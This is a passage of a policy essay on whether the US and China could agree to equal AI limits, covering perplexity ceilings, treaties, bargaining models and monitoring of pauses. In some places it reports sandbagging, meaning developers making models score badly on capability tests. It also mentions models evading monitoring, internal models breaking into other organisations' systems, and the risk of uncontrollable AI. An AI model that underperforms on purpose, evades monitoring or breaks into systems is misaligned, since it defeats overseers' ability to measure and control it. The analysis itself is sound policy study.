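A limit on what a model can do, regardless of what went into it, would avoid that problem. One candidate measure for such a limit is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 that developers should use it to compare their models. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

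A language model works through text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Take a text of four tokens, and suppose a model gave the tokens that really came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of their average, where the average is the kind that multiplies the numbers and takes a root:

perplexity = (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4)^(−1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

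The model's average uncertainty per token was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the stronger.

Developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to some stated standard. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 with natural logarithms. The loss is this low because OpenAI tests its models on its own program code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

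Perplexity reflects better methods as well as more chips, whereas a FLOP ceiling limits only compute. For that reason, an employee of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, called it a much better measure than compute alone, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity has also been falling quickly. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since.

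Comparing models from different developers is harder than comparing models from the same one. Suppose a model gives a certain word a probability of 1/16. If its software treats the word as one token, the perplexity is 16. If the software cuts the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the model predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, so a comparison that ignored this would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit.

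The fix is to score everyone per word or per character on the same text. Several OpenAI researchers replied that this would be easy, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a third party could put together a shared test. An agreement with China would add a problem that two American companies don't have, because the share of Chinese text in the test would affect which country looked closer to the limit.

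### Anthropic's reply

Perplexity also measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that now follows, in which developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

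His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table lists their loss and their score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, as *Over eight months of progress in two* explains. The figures come from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
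| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also have nearly the same perplexity. A limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would barely have slowed OpenAI until about the start of 2026.

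A limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this approach is riskier because it is more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

Developers could cheat on this test by making their models score badly, which is much easier than cheating on most tests, where the aim is to score too well. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing one, so a single Z in the test text makes the product of the token probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite. The model would pass under any limit and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch a trick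 that crude, but they would have a harder time with a company that changed how it split text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, since both can be honest engineering choices. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to give a model some extra training to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden.

Perplexity still has some use as a measure. Davidmanheim thinks developers would find it harder to game than most other measures, and Larsen and colleagues favour a limit on it as a first standard that companies could improve later. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not account for later training, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Kaplan would rather track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are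 closer to what governments worry about, but they lack the convenience of a single number.

All of these proposals are for companies. If the United States and China adopted a common capability limit as governments, the American developers would reach it first and stop. Given their lead of four to nine months, they would wait about that long for the best Chinese models to catch up. The two countries would then have models of equal measured quality for as long as the limit held, although the United States could still run far more copies.

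The equality might not survive an increase in the limit. While the limit held, researchers would keep finding better methods without using them on larger models, and the side with more unused methods would jump ahead as soon as the limit rose. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in training methods could come as early as 2027. Theft could also upset the arrangement. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects China to steal the accumulated methods at some point, which would probably end the slowdown. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on algorithms too.

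### Public research as parity in knowledge

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would require companies to publish their research. This would equalise knowledge too, since a laboratory in Beijing could read the same papers as one in San Francisco. Neither government would need to measure what the other knew or agree on a unit for doing so, so they would avoid arguments over tokens and test texts.

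The leader would lose more from this equality, because it has more unpublished work to give away. A country also can't take back an idea that its rival has read, whereas Britain could have built battleships again after leaving the naval treaty. But a rival would still need chips to use the published methods. One commenter on Plan A estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is roughly right, American laboratories would still make most of the discoveries and be better placed to apply them, even if they had to share every one.

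The most persistent critic in the same discussion wants the opposite. He argues that researchers have sped up AI by giving their ideas away, as Google did with its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He would restrict advanced work to researchers with security clearances and put Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. This would also be a form of parity, but only between the two governments.

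Another participant asked what would happen if those laboratories found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it in secret on a modest number of chips. Publishing the method would not solve this problem, since it would give everyone else access too. The critic replied mostly that the delay would be worth having. Requiring open research is a reasonable way to stop one side from building a hidden lead, but it makes a breakthrough more dangerous.

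### Equality in use

Equal use could mean that both countries can run the same amount of AI, that both can use the same models, or that both accept the same prohibitions.

Equal capacity to run models again depends mostly on compute, but the two countries would also have to agree on what counts as equal. China has about four times as many people as the United States. Equal national ceilings would leave each American with about four times as much AI capacity as each Chinese citizen, while equal ceilings per person would give China four times the American total. Talks on that question could fail as the cruiser talks of 1927 did.

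Equal access would mean that people in both countries could use the best models on the same terms. A treaty could require any company that sells a model in one country to offer it in the other at the same price. That would spread the economic benefits fairly evenly without anyone having to count chips. But the company would still run the model on its own servers, and its government could order it to cut off the service, so no defence ministry would depend on it. Access also helps the follower catch up, since it can train its own models on those models' answers, which the American crackdown on distillation is meant to prevent. The rule would also not cover models that companies keep for themselves. 机器之心 counts three unreleased ones on Anthropic's chart, from August, September and November.

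An equal prohibition is the simplest limit to write, and one example already exists. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had about 3,700 warheads at the time and China about 600, but the principle applied to both in the same words. It would apply in the same way if China had the larger arsenal or the better AI, so a shift in leadership gives neither side a reason to ask for new terms.

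The statement was easy to agree to, at least for Washington, because US nuclear policy had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in such decisions. The White House published it as a sentence in an account of the meeting, which falls well short of codified parity. It doesn't provide for inspections. It also doesn't define control, so a president who has ten minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation is arguably still in control of the decision.

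Some treaties ban weapons outright instead of limiting their number. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons for all its members equally, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a very large secret programme for years. Bans on using AI to attack power grids or nuclear command systems would carry the same risk of secret violation, though an attack on a power grid would be easy to notice.

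### The effect of published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, its internal numbers, can't take them back. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are already public, so a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would come too late to affect them. Other developers can also train published models further with reinforcement learning, using a small fraction of the original computation. Unless the rule counted the operations that went into the starting model, a country could far exceed the ceiling through a series of runs that each stayed under it.

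If one developer published the weights of a model at the capability limit, everyone else would reach the limit the same day, and the follower would no longer need four to nine months to catch up. Publication would also help with checking if the developer released the version from before reinforcement learning, because anyone could measure its perplexity. Plan A's rule of open research would already let everyone read the methods, and published weights would give them the finished model too.

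Published weights give both countries equal access to a model without a treaty, but only if its developer chooses to publish them. At the moment that favours the United States, because Americans can download the best Chinese models, whereas the leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers. Parity in access would therefore require much more of American companies than of Chinese ones. Downloads do not equalise capacity, which still depends on chips.

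How well a prohibition works depends on who has to keep it. The nuclear statement concerns a decision that only governments make, and downloadable models don't change that. A promise that neither country will allow AI-assisted attacks on the other's hospitals is harder to keep, because criminal gangs that are not party to it can download a model and often strip out the safeguards its developer trained in.

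### Compute, models and use compared

The table compares these options with compute. The last column matters because a government that would stay ahead under equal terms has less reason to refuse them.

| Made equal | Can governments count it? | Does it track power? | Does equality leave the leader ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, though they must agree on a unit and find smuggled chips | Well for the scale of AI work, moderately for quality | Only through better software |
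| Size of training runs | Yes, if they can see what chips are doing | Less each year, as methods improve | Yes, in existing models for a time and in the number of copies |
| Capability, measured by perplexity | Partly, with auditors inside companies | Well for pretraining, badly for reinforcement learning | For four to nine months in quality, and longer in the number of copies |
| Research knowledge | No | Partly, since using it takes chips | Yes, through compute |
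| Access to the best models | Only for models on sale | For the economy more than for the military | Yes, because it controls the servers |
| Prohibited uses | No, there is nothing to count | No | Yes, completely |

Compute is still the best basis for Premise 2, since governments can count it about as well as they can count tonnage. A ceiling on training runs requires the same chip count plus knowledge of how each side uses its chips, so it works better as an addition to a compute agreement than as a replacement. Perplexity comes closer to measuring what worries both governments, but a rival with a motive to score badly could probably do so, and neither side would want to rely on the other's test results for its security.

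Equal prohibitions could survive any change in who leads, and the two governments have already agreed to a small prohibition of this kind. Such prohibitions can make a shift less dangerous, but they don't change which country is ahead. The options that would require the United States to give up the least also do the least to create parity. Compute is the easiest to count, but equal limits on it would require the United States to give up the most.

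## Whether the leading country would concede parity

In 1921 Britain had the strongest navy in the world and agreed to give up that position by treaty. An equal limit on compute would require the United States to do much the same with its lead in AI. The third premise therefore depends on why Britain conceded and whether those reasons apply to the country that leads in AI today.

### Why Britain agreed to equality

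Britain was short of money. Interest on its war loans was about £1 million a day, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site, and David Lloyd George's government set up a committee under Sir Eric Geddes to look for savings. In the site's account, the government was prepared to lose naval superiority to the United States to spend less, and a treaty allowed it to settle for parity. In March and April 1921 Arthur Lee, the minister in charge of the navy, made clear that Britain was ready to discuss disarmament.

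The United States also had the means to outbuild Britain for as long as it liked. In 1914 it made 28.8 million tons of iron and steel to Britain's 10.5 million, according to *Analogy and Strategy*, a 2021 essay in American Affairs. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* cites a telegram from the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, to Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation in Washington. Curzon feared that if the conference failed, Britain would have to join an arms race.

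The American demand was fairly easy to grant because it did not require Britain to accept second place. Braisted, in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, reports that American naval officers insisted on parity with Britain and on a navy at least one and two-thirds the size of Japan's.

Britain also wanted American goodwill. It owed the United States over $4 billion in war debts, and Canada was pressing it to drop its alliance with Japan, which Americans disliked. Long before 1921, Britain had stopped preparing seriously for war with the United States. By 1907 it kept nearly nine-tenths of its battleships in home waters and relied elsewhere on understandings with the Americans, the Japanese and the French (Portzer, Trejo and Shannon 2020, *Lessons on Aging Gracefully*).

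Finally, Britain got something in return. The Americans stopped work on 13 capital ships, all designed for 16-inch guns, a size no British battleship then carried. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers it had ordered only weeks before the conference. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, a dissertation on the British decision, describes Britain as ceding parity. That is fair, since Britain still had the larger fleet, though it expected to lose that lead anyway.

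### The commitment problem

A leading country in decline has a reason to refuse a bargain even when the terms look good. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argues that two governments that both know how a war would probably end should prefer to agree on a similar division and avoid the destruction. One of his explanations for why they sometimes fight anyway is that neither can bind itself to keep a promise once the balance of power has changed.

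A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. A leader and a follower have something worth 100 to divide in each of two periods. The leader can force a confrontation at the start, which destroys a tenth of the total and gives it an 80 per cent chance of taking everything that is left. On average that is worth:

0.8 × 0.9 × 200 = 144

If the leader waits, the odds reverse, and the follower has the 80 per cent chance in the second period. The follower could then take 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 by force, so nobody would believe its promise to accept less. The most that it can credibly offer the leader is the whole of the first period and what remains of the second:

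100 + (100 − 72) = 128

The leader does better by forcing the confrontation, although peace would have left 200 to share instead of 180. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the follower could take 36 by force at the start and 72 later, a shift of 36, while a confrontation would waste only 20.

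The confrontation need not be a war. Powell applies the same reasoning to coups and to governments that write their policies into law before they lose office. In AI, the confrontation could be an attack on the other side's data centres or an all-out push for a lead the follower could never close.

A promise to share future gains doesn't solve the problem, because the follower will be strong enough to break it. A ceiling is more useful because it limits the follower's strength directly. If a ceiling held the two sides equal in the second period, the follower could take only 45 by force and could credibly offer the leader up to 155, which is more than 144. Any limit that kept the follower's chance of winning below about 62 per cent would be enough. A ceiling works only if the follower can't exceed it in secret or faster than the leader can respond.

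Concessions made in advance also help. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a shorter restatement of the theory, notes that the commitment problem eases when the rising side can reliably hand over more, for example because of outside aid. The United States made an advance concession when it scrapped ships in 1922, because a later president could not have put them back together.

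Powell also covers bargains over sources of power, such as a fortified border region. Compute and algorithms are examples, since a leader that hands them over is weaker in the next round of talks. James Fearon, another political scientist, had shown that the two sides can still avoid war if each concession shifts the balance only a little. Powell finds that a sudden shift can cause a war only if it is fairly large. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the value at stake, the follower's chance of winning must rise by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain, which is 11 percentage points when *d* is a tenth.

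The 1922 treaty spread its concession over many years of ship replacement. Selling China more chips every month would also be gradual, but publishing all of the leader's unpublished research at once would be closer to a sudden change. However, *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that extends these models to shifts lasting many periods, finds that even a relatively slow shift can lead to preventive war if it persists.

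### Racing compared with an equal ceiling

Most leaders choose between a treaty and continued competition, not between a treaty and an attack. The same two periods, each worth 100, can show when an equal ceiling is the better choice.

Suppose that each country receives a share equal to its share of their combined power. The leader starts with 80 per cent, and racing costs each country 10 per period. Under an equal ceiling neither pays for the race. The leader keeps some of its advantage for a while, as Britain did, so it receives 70 in the first period and 50 in the second. If it expects to receive a share *S* of the second period by racing, its choice is between:

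racing: 80 + *S* − 20 = 60 + *S*

equal ceiling: 70 + 50 = 120

The leader should concede if it expects *S* to be below 60. However, the follower might use the first period to prepare and then break the agreement. If that left the leader with 20 in the second period instead of 50, each percentage point in the probability of a break would reduce the value of conceding by 0.3.

| Second-period share the leader expects from racing | Value of racing | Value of an equal ceiling that holds | Highest risk of a breach at which conceding is still better |
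|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 120 | 67% |
| 50 | 110 | 120 | 33% |
| 60 | 120 | 120 | 0% |
| 80 | 140 | 120 | Conceding is never better |

A more expensive race makes conceding more attractive. If racing cost 20 per period, the leader would concede at any expected share below 80.

Britain was near the top of this table. It expected the Americans to overtake it and could hardly pay for the ships it already had, so it could accept a good deal of risk that the Americans would cheat.

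The risk of a breach matters more in the middle rows. The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that its Plan A would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. At that risk, the leader in the example would concede only if it expected its share to fall below about 46.

### Which country is in Britain's position

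Comparing the United States today to late Victorian Britain, and China to the rising America, works well for manufacturing. American Affairs makes this comparison for the economy, and Portzer and colleagues compare the US Navy with the British navy of that period, both with China's industrial growth in mind. Britain produced 22.9 per cent of the world's manufacturing output in 1880 and America 14.7 per cent, but by 1913 Britain had fallen to third place.

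American Affairs also lists differences. Britain was a small country that needed an empire to match America's size, whereas the United States and China are both big enough to produce on a huge scale. The essay describes the American advantage in technology as real but shrinking.

The United States leads in AI, as Britain led at sea in 1921, but its prospects are like those America had then. It is ahead in models and compute, it has more money to spend, and its share of new compute is rising. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* cites a study in which stricter American controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A government that expects that future is in the bottom row of the table.

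The case for expecting China to overtake the United States in AI rests on China's industrial strength. A critic of Plan A, in an exchange with the AI Futures Project, estimates that American models are about eight months ahead but says China leads in electricity, electrical transformers, batteries, rare earths, industrial robots, older types of computer chip and much else. The critic is unsure whether the American lead will grow or shrink.

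The naval precedent shows how long industrial strength can take to become naval power. The United States made more iron and steel than Britain in 1890, 9.3 million tons to 8 million. In 1906 it still had only 15 battleships to Britain's 61, according to American Affairs. It reached parity in 1922 because Congress had decided to pay for a great navy.

China's problem is different because its government is already willing to pay. Anthropic notes that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the American export controls, but that Chinese chipmakers still lack extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, and cannot make advanced memory at scale. Money and steelworks were enough to build battleships, but China cannot buy these lithography machines while the United States and its allies refuse to sell them. If it learned to make them, its advantage in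 electricity and construction would matter much more, and the Americans would have to revise their forecasts quickly.

### American arguments for keeping the lead

The American government talks as if it expects to stay ahead. In May 2026 Donald Trump put off signing an executive order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to a news report republished by Senator Banks's office (2026). Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. Bessent thought the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss safeguards at all.

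In April, Bessent put the US lead at only three to six months, according to Curtis in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In September, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Even a short lead can have military value. Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, to a small group of partners so they could repair their own systems. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with its help than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American systems before anyone had repaired them. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that a lead of six days would matter for this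 reason.

Bessent's other argument is about trust. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Center, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, thinks this leaves open whether he would change his mind if China agreed to slow down. Taken literally, his objection is to the risk that China would break an agreement, which good inspections could reduce. His other remarks suggest that he would want to stay ahead even if China kept its word.

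Anthropic's paper makes the fullest case against parity. Anthropic argues that the country with the best AI will set the rules for everyone else, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use the technology for repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and powerful AI could do much of that work. Anthropic wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to data centres abroad and prevent Chinese companies from copying American models. It thinks these measures could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

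Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous in itself, because companies on both sides would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It thinks safety talks with China would go best while the United States has a large lead.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, since Chinese models compete with its own. The argument about repression is still serious, and an equal ceiling would not address it. The argument about a close race is a weaker objection to codified parity than it looks. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, Chinese models are a few months behind and neither side is under any limit, so both hurry. Under a ceiling that both countries trusted, a company would gain much less by hurrying.

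### Terms that both governments could accept

Friedman doubts that any terms would suit both governments. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections to check compliance would not make either government want the agreement.

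The example shows when Friedman would be right. An American government that expects to hold 80 per cent of the second period would want at least 140 of the total 200. If China expects racing to bring the two countries level, it would want at least 50, which is 20 from the first period plus 50 from the second, less 20 for the cost of the race. The two demands add up to 190, which leaves just enough room for a deal. If China expected to pull ahead and take 70 in the second period, it would want at least 70, and no division could satisfy both.

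A deal exists as long as the two forecasts of the American share differ by no more than 40 points, the total that the two countries would save by not racing. The deal may not be for parity, however. When the United States wants 140, both would sign terms of about 70 to 30, an agreed ratio much like the one Japan accepted in 1922. Better inspections would matter in the middle rows of the table, where a leader is close to conceding parity and worries about cheating, but not in the bottom row.

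Forethought objects that an agreement could leave the United States worse off than if it had never signed. Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States in both compute and algorithms. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres as planned if the deal collapsed, given the cost to its own economy. The two countries would then be racing again with a much smaller gap between them. Forethought thinks that China's industrial strength could let it win that race, and that this would probably end in a single global dictatorship.

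This is Powell's problem of bargaining over a source of power, and it gives a leader good reason to want concessions it can reverse. Forethought itself calls the objection "far from decisive" and thinks Plan A reduces the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. Readers who think an AI takeover is unlikely will weigh the two risks differently.

In its exchange with the critic, the AI Futures Project replied to the related question of why China would want a deal if it was not falling behind. It conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it was catching up, but argued that the United States would then have more. In general, it wrote, "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal". This holds in the example. If the leader expects to keep 80 per cent, the follower gets 20 in total by racing and 80 under an equal ceiling,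 while the leader loses 20 by agreeing.

Both governments must agree to a deal, so a change in the forecast doesn't help if it only makes one government want a deal while the other loses interest. They are most likely to want a deal at the same time if neither can tell who will be ahead in a few years. The powers of 1921 were in roughly that situation, since neither public wanted to pay for the race.

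### The fear of losing control

Many researchers and some officials think both countries could lose the AI race, because companies in a hurry might build AI systems that nobody can control. The discussion so far has assumed that one country wins. The risk that both lose changes what a country far ahead stands to gain or lose by conceding parity.

Suppose that racing carries some chance of a disaster in which both countries lose the whole of the second period, and that an equal ceiling removes that chance. A leader that expects to hold 80 per cent would give up 20 points by conceding. It would still race if it put the chance of disaster below 25 per cent, because its expected loss would then be less than 20 points. If the disaster also destroyed what the leader would have gained in later years, for a total loss of 400 points, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent. The argument over conceding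 is therefore largely about how likely such a disaster is and how much it would destroy.

The Center for American Progress argues that the danger is already visible. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Center thinks Beijing also has reason to worry, because a runaway AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's hold on power. It suspects that Chinese leaders are confident about their own companies and more afraid that an American company will release a model too early. Xi Jinping said at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization that AI must always remain under human control.

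Americans usually reply that a lead makes safety easier, because a country well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. That is true only while the lead lasts, currently four to nine months. If American companies needed three years to make the next generation of AI safe, even Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would be too short, and they could get the remaining time only with China's agreement. Several leading American developers now support some form of coordinated slowdown, which suggests they think the time needed may exceed the lead.

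China would have little reason to agree to a slowdown that fixed its compute at a tenth of America's. If the United States needed the extra time, it would have to offer something in return, most obviously a move towards equality. The fear of losing control of AI is therefore the strongest argument for an American concession. But that argument depends on the American government sharing the fear, and in November Trump still said publicly that global rules would hold the technology back. He opposed them at the Shenzhen summit while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

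### China's doubts

The two presidents seemed to take the positions one would expect, since the follower wanted common rules and the leader did not. But Xi was asking for coordination on safety, which is much less than an equal ceiling, and China might refuse the ceiling itself for several reasons.

China may not think it needs an agreed parity. The critic of Plan A describes it as a rising and confident power that is unlikely to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history just to avoid being overtaken in AI. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Chinese developers care less than American ones about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and Beijing treats AI as a means of strengthening the economy. Xi has told China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. But a government that plans to use good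 AI everywhere does not lose much by being eight months behind, so it would not concede much for equality.

China might also reject parity because it would have to give up some control. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker system of their own to a stronger international one that exposed their research, limited their military and reduced the Party's power. A ceiling would also bar China from passing the United States later, if its industry eventually gave it the means to do so.

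China also has grounds to doubt agreements with stronger powers. It attended the Washington conference in 1921, where the signatories of the Nine-Power Treaty promised to respect its independence and territory. Japan was one of them, but it invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the others did not stop it. More recently, China has refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on nuclear limits, on the grounds that the countries with far larger arsenals should cut first. Beijing could reasonably make the same argument about compute and ask the Americans to reduce theirs before it accepts any limit.

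American conduct in 2026 has not helped. In September, the United States proposed a joint alert system for AI incidents but kept its chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new curbs on AI chips among the tests facing the relationship after the November summit. An equal ceiling would mean little to China while the United States controlled which chips China could buy. The critic of Plan A adds that Beijing may regard the United States as unreliable, since a new or erratic president could abandon the deal.

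Chinese state television set two conditions for talks in a late-August post quoted by the Center for American Progress. The two sides must separate a "genuine security threat" from mere competition in technology, and any rules must bind American companies equally. Neither condition mentions equal compute. The Center thinks the United States already meets most of the second condition, because American developers face more restrictions there than Chinese models do.

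Powell's theory gives the United States a reason to take these doubts seriously. If the American lead grew to two years, China would face a large shift in power against it and might prefer to act early, by sabotaging data centres, stealing models on a large scale or cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan. The United States would have to make a believable promise about how it would use its strength, and one way to do so would be to cap its own compute. It might accept parity to avoid provoking an attack. Britain never had this reason to concede, because it was in decline and accepted parity to save what it could.

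### When a leader would concede

The United States would have the same main reason to concede parity as Britain did if it expected to be overtaken. That would probably take a visible change in China's ability to make chips, comparable to the American warships under construction in 1921. A narrower gap in test scores would be less convincing, because a model can lose its place one month and regain it the next. Current forecasts of Huawei's output point against such a change.

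A leader that did not expect to be overtaken could still concede parity if racing became expensive or frightening enough. A serious accident would do more than any argument to bring about that concession, especially if Washington concluded from it that making AI safe would take longer than its lead allowed. The leader would also need to believe that slowing down without Chinese agreement would be useless, and that China would not agree unless it got a better position.

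A leader is more likely to accept equality in stages, with a margin at the start and a right to stop if the other side cheats. Friedman recommends beginning with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that both sides can reverse, including some conditional relief from export controls. He also points out that a president could not carry out Plan A alone, since companies own the data centres, Congress makes the laws, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

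China would have to make a concession first, as the United States did when it scrapped its unfinished ships. It has no stock of advanced chips that Washington would want destroyed, but it could open its data centres to inspectors before the United States did, accept limits on new chip factories or guarantee supplies of rare earths, although it could later cut off those supplies. Limiting chip factories is the closest match to scrapping the ships of 1921, because China would be giving up strength it might have in future, and would need years to build the factories if it later abandoned the limits.

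None of these conditions holds at the end of 2026. The United States expects to stay ahead in compute, its government does not think the race is too dangerous to run, and China has not offered to give up anything comparable. Washington has more reason to sign a ratio that keeps it ahead than to accept parity, though Beijing has strong reason to dislike such a ratio.

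## Whether an agreement between equals would last

In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), rivals of similar strength have less time to react to each other's cheating than a clear leader and follower do, so an agreement between them to pause AI development costs more to police and fails sooner. The naval treaty gives some reason to expect nearly the opposite, because Japan, the country that walked out, had a smaller share, and equals have no lower rank to resent.

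During the pause in the model, both countries stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. Their compute keeps growing, unlike under a ceiling on chips. The result still matters for codified parity, because equal compute would make the United States and China much closer in strength.

### The payoffs of pausing and cheating

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits. The response window is the time a country has to act on the other's breakout before it loses its position. In Gan's model, each government chooses between honouring the pause and breaking out. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control over what follows is worth 4. If both pause or both break out, they split control evenly. Running an AI programme reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out the value of both survival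 and control. Its probability is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one breaks out and 40 per cent if both do.

| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating (C): both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaking out (T): it advances and the other does not answer in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Racing (R): both countries advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
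| Waiting (S): it pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each if both had paused.

Monitoring changes the odds. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would uncover a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that they uncover a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets only the racing payoff. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the average of the two outcomes is no better than cooperating:

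(1 − e^(−*mw*)) × R + e^(−*mw*) × T ≤ C

This is the same as *m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]. The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the response window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

They also have to think the monitoring is worth its price. Suppose each pays η for every unit of *m*. Cooperation then leaves it with C − η*m*, which must be at least the 1.0 that it would get from racing, so *m* can be no higher than (C − R)/η. A level of monitoring that both deters cheating and is worth paying for exists only if:

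ξ/*w* ≤ (C − R)/η

With η set at 27, the right-hand side is 1.5/27, or 0.0556, which is one finding every 18 months. The shortest response window that satisfies the condition is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

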